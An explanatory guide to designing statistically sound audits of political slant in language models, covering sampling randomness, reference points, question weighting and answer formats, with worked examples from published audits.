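# How to design a statistically sound audit of political slant in language models

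## What is an audit of political slant, and what can it borrow from opinion surveys?

An audit of political slant tests whether a language model's answers favour one political side. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take a written request, called a prompt, and produce text in reply. Because a single lopsided answer could be chance, the auditor puts contested political questions to the model many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and records the stance of every answer, meaning the position it takes on the question. The auditor then calculates whether the answers as a whole lean, which way, and how far. *Slant* means a systematic tendency, and it must be measured against a stated reference point, such as the midpoint of a scale or the views of a country's voters.

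An audit of political slant most closely resembles an opinion poll. For about a century, pollsters have studied how the form of a question changes the answer, and auditors can use much of what they learned. Some of it doesn't apply, though, because language models differ from human respondents, starting with how they produce an answer.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes a "weighted random choice" among the tokens, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats the process.

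A setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has the score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two are in play, "agree" and "disagree", and at T = 1 their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 0.5 the gap widens to 0.69 against 0.31; at T = 2 it shrinks to 0.55 against 0.45. As T falls towards 0, "agree" takes everything. Settings usually run from 0 to 2, with a ceiling of 1 for Claude models, according to *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025). The researchers behind that study had to discard the answers they collected at 2.0, because the text so often strayed from the format they had asked for.

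A random word choice early in an answer also affects what follows. An answer that happens to open with "Supporters" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Critics". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, notes that a model can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions at any temperature above zero, even when nothing in the context explains the difference.

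Setting the temperature to 0 does not quite remove the variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recounts a test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs of one large open model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. The main cause is server load, according to a passage from the Thinking Machines piece that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes with the traffic. This slightly changes the arithmetic, which occasionally changes the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. With software that removes this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

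*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives figures for two small models. Exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct text in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, while at 0.7 almost every run produced something new. (New text is not the same as a new stance. Two answers can differ in every sentence and still both oppose a tax rise.)

Worse, temperature 0 hides how strongly a model leans toward an answer, which is what the auditor wants to know. In the two-token case, a model that would agree 51 times in 100 at T = 1 and one that would agree 99 times in 100 both agree every time at T = 0. *GYROval* cites a similar warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of model testing. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4, though the model had not changed.

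Auditors increasingly can't choose the temperature anyway. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it, and OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone auditing such a model has to accept the randomness in its answers and collect enough of them to measure it.

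### From one quiz to 88,110 answers

The first audits mostly ignored all this. Around 2023, researchers measured chatbots' political leanings with ready-made questionnaires, most often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. The quiz-taker agrees or disagrees with a list of propositions, and the website plots the result as a point on two axes, one economic and one social. In the simplest audits, a researcher gave the model each proposition once, told it to pick one of the listed options, and reported the point.

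A single pass of this kind records one draw per question. If a model would agree with a proposition 60 times in 100, there is a 40% chance that the one recorded answer is something other than agreement. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with the quiz itself. The quiz's makers have published little on how they wrote the propositions, or on whether and with whom they tested them. Some propositions have no bearing on politics (one concerns astrology), and others use loaded wording that steers the reply. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Röttger and co-workers, which showed that changing the instructions before a proposition significantly alters the model's responses.

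Their own audit is a good specimen of the fuller kind, and it shows the parts that nearly every audit has.

The *questions* were 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two long-running academic surveys. Two of the researchers marked each statement as left or right, and as economic or cultural.

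For the *prompts*, the team used three versions of every statement: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. For example, one statement praised a strong leader who can ignore parliament, and its reversal praised a democratic leader who works with parliament. The team put ten openings before each version, ranging from a 1-to-5 scale to a plain request for an opinion to nothing, which made 30 forms of each question.

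Each of 11 models gave three *answers* to each form, for a total of 89 × 30 × 11 × 3 = 88,110. Most were free text, so the next step was *coding*, or sorting the answers into categories. Another, smaller model labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

Last came the *score*. For the statements on one side, take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree, leaving out the unrelated ones. Call the results B(left) and B(right). Then

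score = (B(right) − B(left)) / 2

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Say a model agrees with left statements in 70% of answers and disagrees in 20%, so that B(left) = 0.5, and agrees with right statements in 30% and disagrees in 60%, so that B(right) = −0.3. Its score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would score 0, and here the reversed statements earn their keep: on a questionnaire with mostly left-wing statements and no reversals, a simple count of left-wing answers would make the same habit of agreeing look like a left-wing slant.

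With this design, Faulborn and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions generally scored further left than those without it. They also found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the slant of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the academic survey items, and that scores often changed with the form of the prompt. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the method is now more useful than the scores for particular models.

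Other audits follow opinion polls more closely. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put questions from the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center to 43 models. One question was whether to use the military to stop illegal border crossings, with an instruction to choose one of five options from "Strongly favor" to "Strongly oppose". Most of the models leaned left or centre-left on this measure. Users who ask about the border in ordinary conversation don't provide a list of options, and the forced choice may produce a stance that free text would not.

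### Proportions, standard errors and clusters

Scores like these are estimates, and a little statistical vocabulary is enough to describe how far to trust them. Suppose an auditor puts one question to a model 100 times and 60 answers agree. The *proportion* is 60/100, or 0.60. Another 100 answers would probably not give exactly 60. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, which here is the share of agreement over an endless run of answers. For a proportion p from n independent answers it is

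SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% *confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.50 to 0.70. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Halving the standard error, and so the width of the interval, takes four times as many answers.

Suppose instead that the 100 answers come from ten questions, each asked ten times. If the model always agrees on six questions and always disagrees on four, the proportion is still 0.60. But the ten answers to each question form a *cluster*, a group of answers that resemble one another because they share something. Here the answers within each cluster are identical, so the last nine add nothing to the first. If the ten questions stand in for a wider range of political matters, the auditor has only ten pieces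 of evidence. The standard error is √(0.24 / 10) ≈ 0.155, and the interval runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.90. An auditor who used n = 100 would report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Answers can also cluster by topic, country or model.

### What a century of polling offers

Survey researchers have found many ways that seemingly trivial choices change people's answers. Asking people about their own finances first may change how they judge the current government. Mentioning that a well-known politician backs a policy can shift support for it. Even the interviewer's race can affect answers. People without firm views are the most susceptible.

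The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people mostly do not look up a stored opinion when a pollster calls. They answer from whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds at that moment, so an attitude is something like an average over the answers a person might have given. This theory carries over surprisingly well to language models, because a model actually has a spread of possible answers, and an auditor can estimate the average as closely as the budget allows.

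An audit can also borrow tools from polling. The big academic surveys supply questions with a documented history of use on real people, which the Political Compass Test lacks. A split-ballot experiment randomly assigns different forms of a question and compares the answers to measure how much the form matters. Poll statisticians have long known how to calculate standard errors for clustered answers, such as those from several people on one street. The same methods apply when an audit asks a model one question ten times.

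### Where the comparison with a person breaks down

Pollsters comparing two wordings of a question give each wording to a different group of people, because a person who has just answered one version remembers it, and that affects their answer to the other. A language model carries nothing over into a fresh conversation if any memory feature is off. An auditor can therefore put both wordings to the same model, a thousand times each if necessary, and compare the answers directly.

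A thousand answers from one model are still answers from one respondent. In a poll, the standard error reflects differences between people, which lets the pollster draw conclusions about a population. In an audit of a single model, it reflects the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of questions. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of that model's behaviour but no information about other models or any public. A result also applies only to the version tested on a given date, because models can change without notice. Faulborn and colleagues complain that the makers of some commercial models alter them without documenting the changes.

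A poll presumes that respondents have opinions to report, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. The political scientist Philip Converse suspected that even many voters have none. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* goes further and denies that a model's answers mean anything. Faulborn and colleagues take a middle position. They treat an ideology as a stable and connected set of ideas, so a model that argues for both sides has no place on a left-right scale. An audit can proceed without settling this dispute if it uses the descriptive definition of political bias from Peng and colleagues, which is a measurable and systematic tendency in what a model produces. Such a tendency can exist with or without a belief behind it. The auditor can then report only that the model's answers favour one side under the conditions of the test, not that the model "believes" or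 "wants" anything.

### Why audits now matter

In the United States, such tests now matter for federal contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in the output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

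The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and for a way to submit complaints. Agencies that need more assurance may also ask for the results and methods of bias evaluations. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics.

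Individual agencies then wrote their own terms. The Department of Energy's letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), supplies a contract clause stating that, by default, an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The contractor must test for systematic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and document the tests. The department can withhold payment if the contractor does not fix a breach. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

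The General Services Administration buys on behalf of much of the government. Its contract clause, in force from October 19, 2026, drops most mentions of the principles and instead asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and that it could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

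Saying that models "systematically favor" one side is a statistical claim, but neither the budget office's memo nor the Energy Department's clause specifies how many questions to ask in a test, how many answers to collect for each, or how large a difference must be to count.

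## What exactly should the audit measure?

An audit can only measure slant relative to a reference point, so the auditor must choose one before testing the model. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage, a left-wing policy, in 60% of its answers. Compared with an even split, it leans left by 10 points. If 68% of the public supports the policy, the model leans right of the public by 8 points. If 90% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support it, the model is twice as far from the Democrats as from the Republicans. At least five different reference points appear in published audits.

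### The middle of a scale

Faulborn and colleagues measured slant from the midpoint of a left-right scale, where a model scores 0 if it agrees equally with left-wing and right-wing statements.

The choice of statements determines where an audit places the political center. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which is a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which is a left-wing answer. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the opposite results to framing, though many people would agree with both statements. An audit that used only one of them would place the model too far right or too far left on welfare policy.

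The team wanted to replace the Political Compass Test with the survey questions, so they scored the 11 models on each set separately. On both, no model was clearly right-wing, and the models without extra training to follow instructions scored near 0. But for four models the two scores differed by more than chance would explain, and the ranking of the models also changed. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.71 for economic statements and 0.60 for cultural ones. Switching questionnaires therefore reversed the order of about 8 of the 55 pairs of models on economics and 11 on culture.

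Even good survey questions don't guarantee a meaningful midpoint. Someone has to label each statement as left or right, and the two researchers who did so sometimes disagreed (their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For example, one statement praises a strong leader who ignores parliament. A model that rejects it scores further left if the statement is labelled right, and further right if it is labelled left. If most voters of both parties also reject such a leader, the audit has recorded a widely shared view as a slant.

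A single scale can also hide slants that cancel out, since a model that is left-wing on culture and right-wing on economics may average 0. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for several dimensions for a similar reason in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. In their audit, closed commercial models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models with downloadable weights. Faulborn and colleagues also report economic and cultural scores separately.

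### The answers of real voters

Surveys of party supporters provide a reference point outside the questionnaire. Under this approach, which Törnberg and Schimmel use, a model is neutral if its answers are equally far from those of each party's supporters. In a simple version, let m be the share of the model's answers that favour a policy, and let d and r be the shares of Democrats and Republicans who favour it. Then

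slant = |m − r| − |m − d|

which is positive if the model is closer to the Democrats. Say 10% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans want the strong leader, and the model endorses him in 5% of its answers. The slant is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, a small lean. On a scale from −1 to +1 with an even split in the middle, the same answers would be 0.90 from the centre.

This measure misleads when a model's answer doesn't take a side. If an answer sets out both positions and the auditor codes it as halfway, then m = 0.5. On a policy that 60% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support, the measured slant is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 towards the Democrats, even though the answer favours neither party. The measured slant can also change from year to year because voters change their minds, even if the model's answers stay the same.

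An audit can compare a model with politicians instead of voters. David Rozado compared AI-generated text with the language of members of the US Congress, using two sets of 1,000 two-word terms, each used far more by one party than the other. Equal use of both sets would count as neutral. But a model that fairly describes a party's policy in the party's own words will look partisan by this measure.

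Either version needs parties from the relevant country. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested six leading models and found that their partisan associations strongly favoured US Democrats over Republicans. For India, both positive and negative associations centred on one party, the BJP. A single left-right score would describe the Indian pattern badly.

### Equal help for mirror-image requests

Users often ask a model to do something for one political side, such as write a speech, find evidence or make a joke. An auditor can send the same request on behalf of each side and compare the results. By this measure, a model is neutral if it helps each side equally, whatever its own stance might be.

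*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The pairs cover nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories, and one pair concerns Democratic and Republican health care policies. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated whether the two answers to each pair matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

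In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are not strictly comparable, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (the standing instructions a company adds before a user's first message), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, gives the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, against 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories and for attempts to persuade the user.

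These percentages don't show which side got the worse answer. A score of 94% on 1,350 pairs means that about 81 pairs were uneven. The model has a slant if the conservative request got the worse answer in all 81, but it is merely erratic if each side did worse about 40 times. To measure slant, an auditor needs to record which side did worse in each pair and subtract one side's count from the other's.

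The audit also needs to define "equal" treatment. As a check on Claude's ratings, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge responses to a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude graded such pairs as failures. Mirror-image requests can also be unequal themselves, if one side has a stronger case or the auditor has written a more extreme position for one side.

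### Both sides' arguments

An auditor can instead check whether each answer, on its own, presents the main arguments on both sides. In the same test, Anthropic recorded this as the share of answers that acknowledge an opposing view. The models ranked very differently on this measure than on even-handedness, although both used the same answers. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 46%. Llama 4, which was last by a wide margin for even-handedness, came fourth with 31%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score for even-handedness.

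OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, includes one-sided coverage in a broader measure. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts: 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, penalises answers on five grounds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
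- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In October 2025 OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0, so in practice a neutral answer scores somewhat above 0. This score also doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. But OpenAI breaks the results down by type of prompt, and found that strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did.

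Counting the arguments for each side works poorly when the user has asked for only one side. A persuasive essay without rebuttals shows slant only if the model adds rebuttals when asked to argue the other side. Counting also works poorly when one side has almost no case. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the model left it to each individual to decide. An auditor who checked only whether both sides were presented would have given that answer the top score for balance.

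### What readers perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall left the judgement to readers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to Americans of both parties, who compared them and judged their slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, about 18 each. On this measure, a model is neutral if readers, on average, see no lean.

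*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), written for Stanford's business school, reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

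One question asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, saying that an execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant and rated the answers better. Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers judged unslanted.

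When the team repeated the study in late summer 2025, readers rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning of the major models. Yet Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test a few months later. The two studies used different questions and possibly different versions of Grok, but both results could be correct even for a single version. A model can take left-wing positions when a user asks what the country should do and still write equally good essays for either party on request.

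Hall acknowledges that readers may perceive an accurate answer as slanted or an inaccurate one as neutral. The average rating also depends on who the readers are. If Republicans rate an answer at −0.4 and Democrats at −0.1, the average is −0.25 in an evenly split sample and −0.19 in a sample that is 70% Democratic. An auditor should therefore fix the mix of readers in advance and publish each group's ratings separately.

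The best reference point depends on the audit's purpose. If a contract bars a vendor from favouring a party, paired requests with a recorded direction measure something close to what the contract prohibits. Distance from voters suits a claim that a model represents one party's supporters better than the other's, and readers' ratings suit a claim about public trust. An auditor can report two or three of these measures, but should name the main one before seeing any answers, to avoid picking whichever gives the most striking result.

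### Choosing the questions

OpenAI also applied its measure to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers to nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries. If one request in 1,000 were political, a model that gave slanted answers to 10% of political requests would have a rate of only 0.01% across all requests.

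The population of questions is all the political questions the auditor wants the result to apply to. The auditor needs a rule clear enough that a stranger could use it to decide whether a question belongs. For a claim about what users encounter, the natural population is the political questions people send, weighted by how often they send them. For a claim about national politics, it might be the issues voters consider most important. OpenAI took topics from the platforms of the main US parties and added cultural issues such as parenting. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose 30 of the most prominent issues in American politics and added some questions their respondents said they would ask. Anthropic counts all its pairs equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

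Weights can decide the verdict. If an audit covers several policy areas, the overall slant is

S = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

where each S on the right is the slant in one area and each W is that area's share of the questions. Take a model that scores −0.5 (left) on cultural questions and +0.5 (right) on economic ones. A list with 70% cultural questions gives 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the model looks left-wing. With 70% economic questions the result is +0.2. An even split gives 0. Each of these auditors could collect a million answers and they would still disagree.

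Hand-picking questions distorts an audit even more. If a model leans left on 50 of 500 questions, right on another 50 and neither way on the remaining 400, an auditor who tries out questions until the answers look striking, and then publishes 50 from one side, will make the model look slanted even though its leanings balance out across the full set. Fringe questions, some of which appear in a Washington Post test, can also bias a question list, because a model that rejects an extreme position may only be agreeing with most voters of both parties.

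A better procedure starts with a list of every topic the rule admits, grouped by policy area. The auditor draws topics at random within each area, in proportion to its weight, and writes the questions so that agreement favours the left about as often as the right. The auditor publishes the list, or at least deposits a dated copy, before collecting any answers. Random selection lets the auditor draw conclusions about the whole list of topics, whereas results from a hand-picked set apply only to the questions in it, however many there are.

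The definition should also specify the tone of the questions. OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. *Beyond Western Politics* found more bias under neutral prompts than under adversarial ones. The two teams measured different things in different models, so neither result refutes the other. But an auditor who tested only one kind of prompt could have missed most of the bias in one of the two cases.

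### When the evidence favours one side

Some political questions have a factual answer that one side dislikes. For example, some people on the right dislike the evidence that humans are warming the climate, and some on the left dislike the evidence that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat. Auditors disagree about whether a model takes a side when it gives the factual answer.

One view is that an audit should not count accuracy as slant. OpenAI's rule against dismissing a user's viewpoint exempts factual disagreement, and its rule on coverage applies only to questions with more than one legitimate view. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which implies that it need not do so elsewhere. Hall agrees that a model should state a conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. The practical argument for this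 view is that if an audit rewarded balance on settled questions, developers could raise their scores by making their models less accurate.

The opposing view is that the exemption can hide a slant, because somebody has to decide which questions are settled. If an AI company exempts ten questions on which the left is correct and two on which the right is correct, it removes ten left-wing answers from its audit and only two right-wing ones. Hall calls deciding what is settled "enormously difficult" and told Harrison that "things we think are facts today may not be facts tomorrow". A model can also mislead by citing only the facts that help one side, and OpenAI counts this as bias even when each fact is correct.

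The first argument justifies dropping the demand for balance on settled questions, but it doesn't justify leaving those questions out of the audit. An auditor can group them separately and test whether the model is as accurate when the facts are awkward for the left as when they are awkward for the right. If it answers correctly 95% of the time when the facts are awkward for the right and 80% when they are awkward for the left, the 15-point gap is evidence of slant, provided the two sets of questions are equally hard. Reviewers from both sides should sort the questions before anyone sees the answers, and any they can't agree on should stay with the contested questions. Many questions need to be split first. A question about the death penalty, for example, can be split into whether it deters murder, which is a matter of evidence, and whether the state should execute murderers, which also depends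 on values.

### Writing down the target quantity

Once these choices are made, the auditor can state the target quantity, the exact number that the audit tries to estimate. In symbols it is

θ = Σ w(q) × s(q)

where the sum runs over every question q in the population, w(q) is the question's weight (the weights add up to 1), and s(q) is the average score of all the answers the model would give to that question, across the chosen forms and users. Written out in words, with the parts in italics to be replaced for each audit, the target quantity might read:

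> We estimate the share of answers that take the Republican position minus the share that take the Democratic position. Refusals and balanced answers count as neither, and 0 is neutral. The estimate applies to model X, version of November 2, 2026, with its public system prompt and default settings, in fresh English-language conversations during November 2026. It covers all contested questions on the 200 policy topics that US voters rank as most important, weighted equally, and is averaged over four wordings of each question and over users who reveal nothing about themselves.

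## Does the answer format decide the result?

The sample definition above doesn't specify how the model has to answer. An auditor can make it choose from a list (forced choice), limit it to a sentence or two, or let it write freely, and this choice can change the measured slant a lot. Suppose a model writing freely gives a balanced answer 90 times in 100, a left-wing answer 7 times and a right-wing answer 3 times. If balanced answers count as neither, the slant is 4 points to the left. If the auditor removes the balanced option and the other 90 answers split in the same 7-to-3 proportion, the model gives the left-wing answer 70 times in 100 and the slant is 40 points, although the model is the same.

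### Making the model choose

Most early audits used forced choice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In ten of them, the researchers told the model to pick one of the test's four options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" without a neutral midpoint.

Röttger's team gave the quiz's 62 propositions to ten models without that instruction. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant one failed to pick about a quarter of the time. The team read 100 of the answers that didn't pick an option. The model argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. The quiz can't score most of these answers, so an auditor who needs a score has to press the model to pick an option.

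Pressing the models to choose an answer had inconsistent effects. The team tried increasingly forceful instructions, some of which claimed that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose. The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose when pressed, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the milder instructions but stopped choosing when the threats began. An auditor who discards unusable answers may therefore compare models on different sets of propositions.

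Next, the team asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text about each proposition, and still told them to take a side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. This pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with listed statements, which disappears in longer writing, than a change of politics. Even so, two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic propositions, and 70% of Mistral's, moved the model to the right on this quiz.

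These models are long out of date, and their exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had similarly noticed that open-ended questions were far more likely than the four-option format to get an unbiased answer (reported in Willison, 2023).

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the forced-choice Political Compass Test on the grounds that a fixed format makes it practical to compare models consistently on a large scale, though it accepts that the test misses open-ended reasoning. The paper also cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires. This offers some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on the choice of questionnaire, but much less that it doesn't depend on the format, because most political questionnaires use the same one.

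Forced choice shows which way a model leans when it can't stay neutral. This is the relevant measure for some software, such as a program that uses a model to approve or reject political advertisements. But the format doesn't show how often the model would have declined to take a side.

### Asking for a piece of writing

People often ask chatbots to write things, and Röttger's next project, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), built an audit from such requests. The team started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations, kept the political ones, and grouped them into 212 issues, such as the legalization of marijuana. Annotators then replaced the topics in the writing requests with blanks, which gave 3,916 templates. One template keeps the user's misspelling from a request for a rude "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment.

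Each issue goes into each template in three versions: neutral, "being a good idea" and "being a bad idea". That makes 2.49 million prompts, of which the team used 636,000. A judge model sorted the answers into six categories, from "only pro" through neutral to "only con", plus refusals.

With the neutral version, all ten models put at least half of their answers into a single category on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and was consistently neutral on 69 of them and consistently for or against on 111. Some of the 111 are uncontroversial, since the list includes domestic violence and racism. But the model also nearly always wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which is controversial, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. The more one-sidedly positive the models were about an issue by default, the less often they wrote a purely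 negative text on request.

To test whether the models' stances were closer to one party's, Röttger and colleagues compared them with those of Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans. They were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. The voter data came from volunteers on the website iSideWith, and the 20 issues were those that appeared in both sources rather than a random sample of American political issues.

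A Swedish team has since adapted the method. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, all in Swedish, and used the same three versions:

107 × 77 × 3 × 6 = 148,302 texts

Most of the proposals came from online voter guides, which also list where each of the eight parties in parliament stands. This let the team measure each model's distance from each party on a scale from 0 (identical positions) to 4 (opposite extremes).

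The Social Democrats, the largest party, were nearest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT mostly wrote balanced text, with a neutral majority on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

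The "neutral" Swedish prompts may not have been neutral, though. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which comes close to asking for the case in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, even though they include leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals have opposing aims. It seems more likely that the models were following the request than that they favoured both. Bruinsma and colleagues themselves warn against interpreting the lack of opposition as political support.

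This weakens the comparison with the parties. If a model tends to argue for whatever proposal it receives, its distance from a party depends partly on how many of the listed proposals that party supports. Balanced writing also distorts these distances, as it does the distances from voters. The guides have no neutral position, so a model that scored 0 throughout would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions. The study is good evidence of what these models write when given such tasks, including how far Grok differs from the rest, but weaker evidence that the models sit midway between the parties.

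### The Washington Post's 30 words

The short answer falls between the fixed list and the full essay, and a dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how much can depend on it. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post test, took its questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Post sent each question with a system prompt that told the model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The original study used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. A reporter then marked whether each of the Post's answers contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

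*Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, only right-leaning arguments in 3% and both in 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both in 57%. Gemini gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% and both in 93%. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40%, only right-leaning arguments in 33% and both in 27%.

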